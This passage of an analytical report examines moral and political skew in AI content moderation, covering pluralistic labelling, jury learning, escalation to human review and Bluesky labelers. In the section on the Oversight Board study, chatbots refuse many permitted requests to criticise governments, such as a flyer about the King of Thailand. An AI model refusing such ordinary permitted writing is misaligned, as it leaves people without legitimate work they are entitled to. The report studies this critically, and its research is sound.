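where *q* is the share of each side's permissible posts that appeal to authority, and *D*, as before, is the skew between authority and care posts. If the shares are 40% for conservatives and 25% for liberals, and the moderator wrongly flags 8% of authority posts and 4% of care posts, *G* is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 percentage points. An audit by party might miss that gap altogether.

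Now suppose the moderator ignores moral appeals but wrongly flags 8% of conservatives' permissible posts and 4% of liberals', a gap of 4 points. With 1,000 posts from each side and the same shares as before, it wrongly flags 6.5% of the authority posts and 5.8% of the care posts. An auditor who sorted posts only by foundation would find a skew of 0.7 points and might blame the appeal to authority, which had no effect.

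Something like this can happen in practice. Wang and colleagues found that attributing the same comments to a Republican instead of a Democrat increased false positives. To separate the effect of moral values from that of political position, an auditor could write many sets of four posts like those in the table, matched for tone, and compare the flags. If the moderator flags the authority versions more often for both positions, it has a moral value skew. If it flags both versions of one position more often, it is reacting to the political position.

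### Refusals to criticise governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of chatbots by the Oversight Board, may offer more direct evidence about authority. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places with restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, and most of the models ran on servers in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking.

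In one case, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a protest flyer about the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's laws against insulting the monarch. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles.

These refusals look like deference to authority, but they may also reflect concern for the user's safety, which belongs to care. When the researchers asked for opinions, the models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often citing legal and physical danger. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and that it cannot identify the cause, which could lie in the training data, alignment training or deliberate restrictions. It is therefore unclear which moral concern, if any, explains the refusals.

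Tests of what a model will write may not show how it moderates, because a model that refuses to write a flyer criticizing a head of state might still allow a user to post one. An auditor could test moderation by submitting two versions of the same critical flyer as user posts, one naming the King of Thailand and the other naming King Charles. The policy prompt would have to state that the forum permits criticism of any head of state, so that a flag on either version would be a false positive.

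## Training labels that keep disagreement

When annotators disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, pluralistic labelling keeps the minority's labels for training, whereas a majority vote discards them. A company recruits annotators with different moral and political views, records who gave each label, trains the moderation model on all the labels, and decides openly how to combine the views into a verdict. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

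### Recruiting annotators and recording their views

Davani and colleagues aimed to recruit at least 500 people per region and 100 per country for D3CODE, the 21-country dataset on offensive language. They capped men and women at 60% each, and wanted at least 15% of each region's participants to be 50 or older, because older people use crowdsourcing sites less. They set no quotas for moral values, which they measured with a questionnaire only after the labelling. A company that wanted a morally balanced pool would have to give people the questionnaire first and recruit by their answers.

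Participants could also say they did not understand a comment, and the researchers left those answers out of their main analysis. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2–4% elsewhere, so discarding these answers removes a slightly larger share of labels from those three regions.

Knowing who gave each label helps to separate disagreement from carelessness. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers labelled every comment as sexist or not. The researchers hid comments with clear answers among the others, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. They probably applied different thresholds for sexism,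 although accuracy on the easy comments does not show how carefully they judged the hard ones.

### Soft labels

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If six of ten annotators flag a post, its soft label is 0.6. During training, the moderator's score *q* is compared with this share *s* using cross-entropy, a measure of error:

$$L = -\left[s\log q + (1-s)\log(1-q)\right]$$

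The error is smallest when the score *q* equals the soft label *s*. If *s* is 0.6, a score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.67 and a score of 0.99 gives 1.85. A majority label would replace *s* with 1. The error at 0.99 would then be only 0.01, so training would push the moderator towards certainty.

Soft labels may change few decisions by themselves. In the earlier example of the "petty tyrants" posts, the moderator trained on three-person majority votes gave scores of about 0.78. One trained on soft labels would give 0.70, the share of annotators who object. At a threshold of 0.5, both flag all of these posts. But a score that matches the share of annotators who object lets the company choose a threshold with a clear meaning. If it decides to flag a post only when at least three quarters of annotators would, the moderator trained on soft labels allows these posts and the one trained on majority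 votes still flags them.

### A prediction for each annotator

A soft label shows how many annotators dissented but not which ones. To keep that information, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a single language model a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. The heads share the layers that process the text. For post *i*, the training error adds up the errors of the heads whose annotators labelled it:

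$$L_i = -\sum_{j\in A_i}\left[y_{ij}\log q_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of annotators who labelled the post, *y* is 1 if annotator *j* flagged it and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the score from the model's output head for that annotator. The model predicts how every annotator would vote on a new post.

The researchers then took the majority of the predicted votes. The result can differ from a direct prediction of the majority label, because most posts had labels from only about three of the 18 annotators, and the majority could depend on which three they were. The model predicts how all 18 would label every post. A company could also combine these predictions differently, and the researchers suggest adjusting them to different value systems.

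A head trained on one annotator's labels has little training data if that annotator labelled few posts. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained one head per group. This requires only anonymous annotator IDs, not information about their backgrounds. Another approach is to show a general language model some of an annotator's past labels and ask it to predict how that person would label a new text. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that pooling these predictions produces competitive soft labels.

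### Results against majority labels

The table compares these methods with training on majority labels. The bullying data come from *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), which used 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had each rated for severity. All five gave the same rating to only 4.1% of the comments. The figures for HateXplain come from Muhumuza and colleagues, those for the social network Gab from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, and those for 13 languages from Belay and colleagues. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

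| Data | Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotator or group heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying severity, Instagram | Macro-F1 | 0.685 | 0.696 | – |
| Sexism, Arabic YouTube comments | Macro-F1 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Disputed posts in HateXplain | Accuracy | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Hate speech, Gab | F1 | 0.573 | – | 0.595 |
| Hate speech, 13 languages | Macro-F1 | 0.612 | – | 0.739 |

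Most of the differences are small. The exception is the 12.7-point gain in the last row, which two failed baselines seem to inflate. The majority-label model for English scored 0.474, about the same as a model that never flags anything. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a working majority-label model on the same English posts, so the labels did not cause the low score. The isiZulu baseline scored 0.210, no better than a constant guess. Without these two languages, the average gain falls to 6.3 points.

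Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither soft labels nor annotator heads solve the problem, and that companies should change how they collect labels. But they scored every model against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted the dissenters' view would lose points.

Bisharat and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how closely the models' scores matched the annotators' shares. The Brier score is based on squared differences and is 0 for a perfect match. Training on soft labels improved it from 0.294 to 0.155. Much of this gain did not require retraining. Dividing the majority-trained model's raw outputs by one constant, which makes the model less confident, brought the score to 0.182, and a 12-parameter adjustment fitted to the annotators' shares brought it to 0.144. Soft-label training followed by the same adjustment reached 0.137. With only five annotators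 per comment, even an ideal model would score about 0.069.

A company could therefore make an existing moderator's scores more realistic with little effort, but its verdicts might not change. When a moderator chooses between two answers, dividing its raw outputs by a positive constant never moves a score across 0.5, so any skew at that threshold stays the same.

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments, soft labels brought the model's scores closer to the share of annotators who chose each label on contested comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A company that raised its threshold to protect contested posts might therefore miss some clear violations.

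On Gab, the annotator heads mainly made the model more lenient. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 50% to 59%, while the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 69% to 60%. It disagreed with the majority-label model on 1,945 posts. The published percentages imply that the heads avoided about 1,130 of the majority-label model's false positives and added about 240 new ones. They also missed about 430 hateful posts that the majority-label model caught, and caught only about 150 that it missed. The majority-label model wrongly flagged the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", which the heads allowed. The post invokes loyalty, but one example can't show how often the majority-label model wrongly flagged such appeals.

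Predicting how a particular person will label an item is harder than predicting the overall spread of labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which teams tested methods on the same data. On a set of possibly ironic replies in nine languages, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Several teams clearly beat the equivalent guess when predicting the spread. The competition did not compare these systems with majority-label training, and its tasks were irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, so it offers only indirect evidence about moderation. All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results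 don't show how well the systems would predict new people's labels.

### Choosing a jury

Suppose ten annotators judge the "petty tyrants" post. Five of them think that protecting people from harm matters more than free speech, and all five flag it. The other five put free speech first, and one of them flags it. The majority label is "flag" and the soft label is 0.6. But if 30% of the forum's users belong to the first group and 70% to the second, the weighted share is

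$$0.3\times\frac{5}{5}+0.7\times\frac{1}{5}=0.44$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the post now stays up. But five people represent 70% of the users, so one more flag among them would have raised the weighted share to 0.58, and the moderator would have flagged the post. Reliable weighting therefore needs many more annotators per group than most datasets have for each post.

*Jury learning* applies the same idea to predicted votes. In the system that Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built, a platform describes who should fill 12 seats, for example six conservatives and six liberals. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. For every new comment *x*, the system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median:

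$$v(x)=\operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\;\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\in J_t}\hat{y}_j(x)$$

*J* is the set of jurors in draw *t*, and *ŷ* is the predicted rating of juror *j*, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The median limits the influence of an unusual draw.

The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, jury learning's predicted ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every annotator. The standard model was worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

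Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to compose juries. In the 16 usable responses, the chosen juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators. There was no independent standard for judging whether the new decisions were better. Compared with the dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people but about the same shares of liberals and conservatives. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a platform balanced its juries by political or moral views.

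### Whose dissent should count

Some disagreement does not deserve weight. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with racist beliefs were lenient about anti-Black posts, so keeping their labels could make a moderation model more tolerant of racism. Gordon and colleagues accept that a platform that selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

Companies can reduce this problem by asking annotators to apply a written rule instead of giving their own opinion, and by testing them with clear cases, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did. An annotator who marks an obvious racist threat as permissible would fail such a test, but one who thinks "petty tyrants" falls just short of harassment would not. The test excludes people for misapplying the rule, whatever their beliefs. It cannot settle borderline posts, where beliefs may still influence the labels. Bisharat and colleagues chose not to filter out unreliable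 annotators because filtering imposes a view of whose judgments are valid, but counting every label equally also imposes such a view.

Companies usually know annotators' age and gender, but these predicted moral values poorly in the study of "canceling". Group membership also predicts labels poorly, as Davani and colleagues found for countries and regions. When Gordon and colleagues removed annotators' identities from their model and left only group membership, its average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The winning team in the Learning with Disagreements task gained a lot from annotators' past labels and almost nothing from demographics, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful.

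A jury of six women and six men may therefore be badly unbalanced in its moral views. A company could record moral values directly, as D3CODE did, and choose jurors by their questionnaire scores. That would balance the jurors' values but not necessarily their verdicts, since D3CODE annotators with similar values often labelled differently.

Choosing the panel also requires a value judgment, because no training method can determine which population it should represent. The weights of 30% and 70% in the example describe the forum's users, but the post also affects the councillors it insults and residents who never visit the forum. If the company counted everyone in town, the moderator would flag the post if the group that puts harm first made up more than 37.5% of the population.

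Jury learning adds a way for other people to see and dispute the choice of jurors. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let anyone test alternatives. They also warn that a company might use its jury to avoid blame, even though the jurors' votes are only predictions and none of the jurors has read the post.

Collecting the necessary information also puts annotators at risk, because records of their politics or sexual orientation could leak. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted communities to label hate speech aimed at those communities, but acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms people. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

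### Effects on moral value skew

None of these studies measured flag rates for different moral foundations, so none shows that pluralistic labelling reduces a skew between them. The closest is a test by Bisharat and colleagues on a dataset of ironic and sincere texts that records annotators' gender. Men and women called about the same share of texts ironic, but their majority answers differed on 26% of the texts. A model trained on soft labels gave scores closer to both groups' labels than an adjusted majority-label model did. It still matched men's labels better than women's, by about the same margin as the majority-label model (0.038 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.037). A shared model gives each text a single score, so it cannot match both groups' labels where they disagree.

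Weighting could remove a skew only under some conditions. Suppose in the slot-machine dispute, the annotators who put preventing harm first flag every rude liberty post and 60% of equally rude care posts, while those who put free speech first flag 20% of both. The table shows the share of annotators who would flag each kind of post under three sets of weights.

| Weight of harm-first group | Liberty posts | Care posts | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
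|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Liberty only |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.32 | Neither |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.48 | Liberty only |

The skew disappears when the group that treats both appeals alike gets more weight. It would remain if a company weighted its annotators to match a community with the opposite balance.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's error analysis provides tentative evidence that annotators' backgrounds could affect how models judge appeals to sanctity and authority. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra without training it on their labels, and it tended to flag religious advice on modesty as sexist, even when the prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism. Arabic models trained on the native speakers' labels had similar overall scores but made the opposite mistake, missing implicit sexism and comments prescribing how women should behave. Because this compares trained models with a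 prompted one, the difference cannot be attributed to keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels. The researchers also did not sort the comments by moral appeal.

To test the methods, researchers could train moderators on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels from D3CODE, then compare their flags on matched pairs of authority and care posts. The majority alone should not decide which posts are permissible, because if it judged authority posts too harshly, the resulting flags would count as correct and the skew would not show up in the false positive rates.

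## Human review of contested posts and community rules

A platform can use disagreement without retraining its moderator, either by sending contested posts to human reviewers or by letting communities and users choose the rules. Before it can send posts to reviewers, it has to find the ones that reasonable people would judge differently.

### When Reddit moderators overrule each other

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit, with help from simple bots that remove comments containing listed words. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 communities over the five years to November 2022. It counts a case as disputed if two or more moderators took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions, which the paper describes as one case in seven. Since every disputed case has at least two actions,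 the share of cases should be lower, at most about 8%. But a case that only one moderator looked at counts as undisputed, so a second opinion might have produced many more disputes.

Many disputes begin when a bot removes a comment and a person restores it. A filter for racist words removed a remark about body fat because it contained "europoor". Another filter, which enforced a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". The paper is inconsistent about how many disputes involved a bot, giving 46% in one place and over 90% in another.

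Disputed cases involved trolling, hate speech and harassment more often than undisputed ones did, while rules about links and formatting caused few disputes. Many disputed comments were also complaints that moderators were secretive or too harsh. These resemble the "petty tyrants" post, so appeals to liberty may be common among disputed comments, but Alipour and colleagues did not tag moral foundations.

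They then gave six language models 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, along with each community's description and rules. The table shows macro-F1 scores for four of the models. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
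| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

No model did clearly better than a coin toss on disputes between people. But the models did equally badly on undisputed cases involving bots, so disagreement is not the only thing that makes a case hard. Some removals depended on facts missing from the models' input, such as the age of the user's account.

The study also treats the last action as correct, so when one moderator overrules another, a model whose decision matches the first moderator's counts as wrong. Moderators who reversed a colleague had on average only 51 days more experience, which is a weak reason to assume that the later decision was better.

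Alipour and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. This requires software that can identify such cases before people have argued over them.

### Comparing the reasons that models give

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, propose asking one model to judge each post from five perspectives: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each of these "agents" decides whether to keep or remove the post and writes a justification. An embedding model compares the justifications, and the software averages the similarity of every pair:

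$$S=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

*N* is the number of agents and *r* is an agent's justification. Five agents form ten pairs. The justifications count as similar if *S* is at least 0.72, and the agents count as agreeing if at least four of them reach the same decision. These two tests sort posts into four states. The table includes results for 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps each annotator's ratings. Human disagreement is the spread of those ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1.

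| State | Reasons | Decisions | Proposed meaning | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Clear case, suitable for automation | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Several routes to one answer | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | Possible value conflict | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | Missing context, ambiguity or noise | 635 | 0.73 |

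More context might resolve a disagreement between agents that describe a post differently. It may not help when they describe the post in the same way but reach different decisions, because the agents then prioritize different concerns. In one such case, a commenter complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The agents identified the same features, including degrading language and a political context. The harm and community agents chose to remove the comment, while the free-expression and legal agents chose to keep it. But it is unclear from the comment who "these people" are, and Wawer and Chudziak accept that this missing context could also explain the split.

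They used the four states to pick out the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most. This gave an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the similarity of the reasons alone and 0.50 for the split in votes alone. When all five agents had the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.50, so the gain depends on the agents' different perspectives. Two other models gave similar results.

The states fit the theory less well than these scores suggest. Annotators disagreed more about the comments in convergent agreement, the state meant for automation, than about those in divergent agreement, although 41 comments are too few to be sure. The annotators' disagreement depended mostly on whether the agents' decisions were split. When they were split, average disagreement among annotators was only slightly higher if the agents gave similar reasons (0.81) than if they did not (0.73).

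The method might not save reviewers much work either. A platform that sent them only the 127 cases of convergent disagreement would miss at least 123 of the 250 comments in the most disputed quarter. If it sent them every split decision, they would have to review 762 of the 1,000 comments, though the agents would probably split less often on ordinary posts.

The panel also has no agent for loyalty, authority or sanctity. The complaint about "everything we built" sounds like an appeal to loyalty, and the agents could agree about posts that people disagree on because of loyalty. Removing the free-expression agent lowered F1 to 0.54, so leaving out a relevant viewpoint affects which posts the system finds.

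### How confidence can hide contested posts

A cheaper method uses the moderator's own score. Software acts on posts that score near 0 or 1 and sends those near 0.5 to a person. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this on 142,658 comments from news sites, using the share of raters who had called each comment toxic. The moderator was an unnamed, inexpensive commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

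Yadav measured how well low model confidence identified the most disputed quarter of comments. The AUROC, the chance that a comment from that quarter ranks as more uncertain than one from the rest, was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was −0.04, so the two were unrelated rather than inversely related. The model scored an insult about someone's "lack of a functioning brain" at 0.96, though only 59% of raters had called it toxic.

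The slot-machine forum shows how this could affect human review. Suppose reviewers have time for two of these four invented posts, and the software sends them the two with scores closest to 0.5.

| Post | Model's score | Annotators who would flag it | Sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Petty tyrants, the lot of them." | 0.96 | 50% | No |
| "Gambling is filth and it rots the soul." | 0.93 | 45% | No |
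| "I'd kill for a decent arcade in this town." | 0.55 | 3% | Yes |
| "Those machines murdered my wallet." | 0.46 | 2% | Yes |

The reviewers spend their time approving two jokes. The moderator flags the two contested posts, and nobody sees them.

Routing posts to reviewers by confidence could even widen a moral value skew. Suppose a moderator wrongly flags 80 of 1,000 permissible liberty posts and 40 of 1,000 permissible care posts, and reviewers correct every wrong flag with a confidence score below 0.7. If half of the wrong care flags but only a tenth of the wrong liberty flags score below 0.7, 20 care posts and 72 liberty posts stay wrongly flagged. The reviewers have corrected 28 errors, but the skew has grown from 4 percentage points to 5.2.

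Confidence is a better signal for some models. Perspective, which was trained on these comments, reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a smaller set. Yadav also got 0.75 from the commercial model by asking it separately about threats, insults and four other kinds of toxicity, then measuring how uncertain its answers were. This method reached only 0.52 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Wawer and Chudziak also used. A platform would therefore have to test any such signal on its own posts.

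Confidence was more useful for reducing the penalty from mistakes. Yadav's main example assigns a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a human review. If a share *s* of raters call a comment toxic, the expected penalty is 5*s* for leaving it up and 1 − *s* for removing it. When raters split evenly, removal has the same expected penalty as a review, 0.5. When one rater in six calls the comment toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of 0.83, and a review lowers that by 0.33.

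Under these assumptions, a platform would remove evenly disputed posts without review. But treating a missed harm as five times as bad as a wrongful removal is a moral choice. If both mistakes are equally bad, evenly disputed posts are the ones most worth reviewing.

### What communities value

Detailed rules can reduce over-flagging, but a community's standards are often unwritten. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise these standards in 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. The models had to distinguish comments in the top 5% by net votes from those in the bottom 70%.

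The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached an AUROC of 0.62 when given the community's description and the comment being replied to. With basic prompts, models missed over 80% of the popular comments. GPT-4o tended to dismiss short jokes as low effort and to penalise swearing that the community didn't mind. Much smaller models, each trained on one community's comments, averaged 0.74. But a single model trained on all 15 communities reached 0.73, so most of the gain came from learning what Reddit users in general vote for.

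Votes are a poor guide to rule-breaking because people can upvote comments that break a rule and downvote permissible ones. Votes also depend on timing and visibility. These comments date from 2016 and 2017. A moderation model trained on votes would have the same problem as one trained on majority labels. In a community where most members put loyalty first, it might learn to flag permissible criticism of the group.

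### User-chosen moderation on Bluesky

On Bluesky, moderation services called labelers attach labels such as "rude" to posts. Users can subscribe to several labelers and choose whether to hide posts with a given label or show a warning, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains. Bluesky has let anyone run a labeler since March 2024, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that community labelers issued 88.7% of all labels that April. Their influence is probably much smaller than that figure suggests. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) points out that Bluesky's own labeler is on by default, while users have to seek out the others.

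Bluesky users cannot opt out of all moderation. Bluesky builds its own moderation into its app and adds the services a user chooses on top, so a user can choose to see "rude" posts but cannot restore one that the company has taken down. Users also have no choice about the labelers that Bluesky runs to comply with national laws. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) do not apply to other apps on the same network, so moderation is not consistent across them.

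In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) says its automated systems flagged 2.54 million possible violations. High-confidence flags could lead to immediate action, while people reviewed the others. But staff applied every "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" label by hand, about 371,000 in all, so a person would see the "petty tyrants" post before it got such a label.

That care takes a lot of time. Users filed about two million harassment reports in 2025, and spending one minute on each would take roughly 90 hours of work a day. Bluesky has also begun to automate some of these judgments. In October 2025 it started an experiment that hides replies behind an extra click if it detects them as toxic, off-topic or in bad faith. Reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%, but that figure does not measure how many permissible replies the system hid.

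People review every appeal at Bluesky, and the company takes the low number of appeals as a sign that most decisions stand unchallenged. The low number is weak evidence, because users can't contest a decision they don't know about. Rodericks (2026), in *Introducing the moderation inbox*, acknowledges that adult-content labels, by far the largest group, usually came with no message. The new inbox shows users the actions taken against them and lets them appeal there.

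Small groups rarely have such resources. In *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*, Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) identify costly work as an obstacle to spreading moderation among many independent services.

### Local rules and the people a post targets

Local rules can protect people whom general rules overlook. Members of Blacksky, a community built on Bluesky's network, vote on new moderation labels. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) describes labels for anti-Black harassment and for "digital blackface", in which non-Black people use images of Black people to express themselves, but gives no figures on how accurately moderators apply them. AT Protocol's November 2026 post *Moderation in Spaces* outlines tools for groups to create their own labels and assign moderators, which may soon make it easier for groups on the network to do the same.

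A label protects only the people who subscribe to the labeler that applies it. If a post urges residents to gather outside a councillor's house, the councillor can hide it, but neighbours who don't subscribe can still read it and turn up. Personal filters are therefore better suited to rudeness than to threats, which a platform has to remove for everyone. A minimum standard for all communities also protects minorities from a local majority that would vote to tolerate abuse of them.

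The choice between personal filters and common rules is partly moral. Jhaver and Zhang surveyed 984 American adults for *Do users want platform moderation or individual control?* Supporters of free speech were more likely to prefer personal settings, while people who thought harmful posts affect others badly were less likely to. A platform that leaves all moderation to users therefore favors the view of people who put liberty first.

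Local rules, like Meta's categories, also change what counts as an error, so an auditor looking for a moral value skew would have to judge each community's posts by its own rules.

### The reviewers' own values

When a post goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer's leanings replace the model's. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Godfrey (2024) interviewed Justin Huang, who studied moderators in more than 100 Reddit communities and found that they were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. The moderators leaned left on average, but Huang says the bias is not limited to one side.

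Reviewers from the affected region may notice what outsiders miss. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. For almost 30% of the posts, all ten annotators found no violation of Facebook's rules. One removed post was a prayer for the dead founder of Hamas, which a reader could take as mourning or as support for the group. Ten people with a shared background may also miss the same things, so their agreement does not prove that Facebook was wrong.

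A platform could give each contested post to two reviewers with different moral outlooks and call in a third when they disagree. This would at least double the workload, but it would also let the platform check each reviewer for skew by comparing how often they uphold flags on posts that appeal to authority and on matched posts that appeal to liberty.
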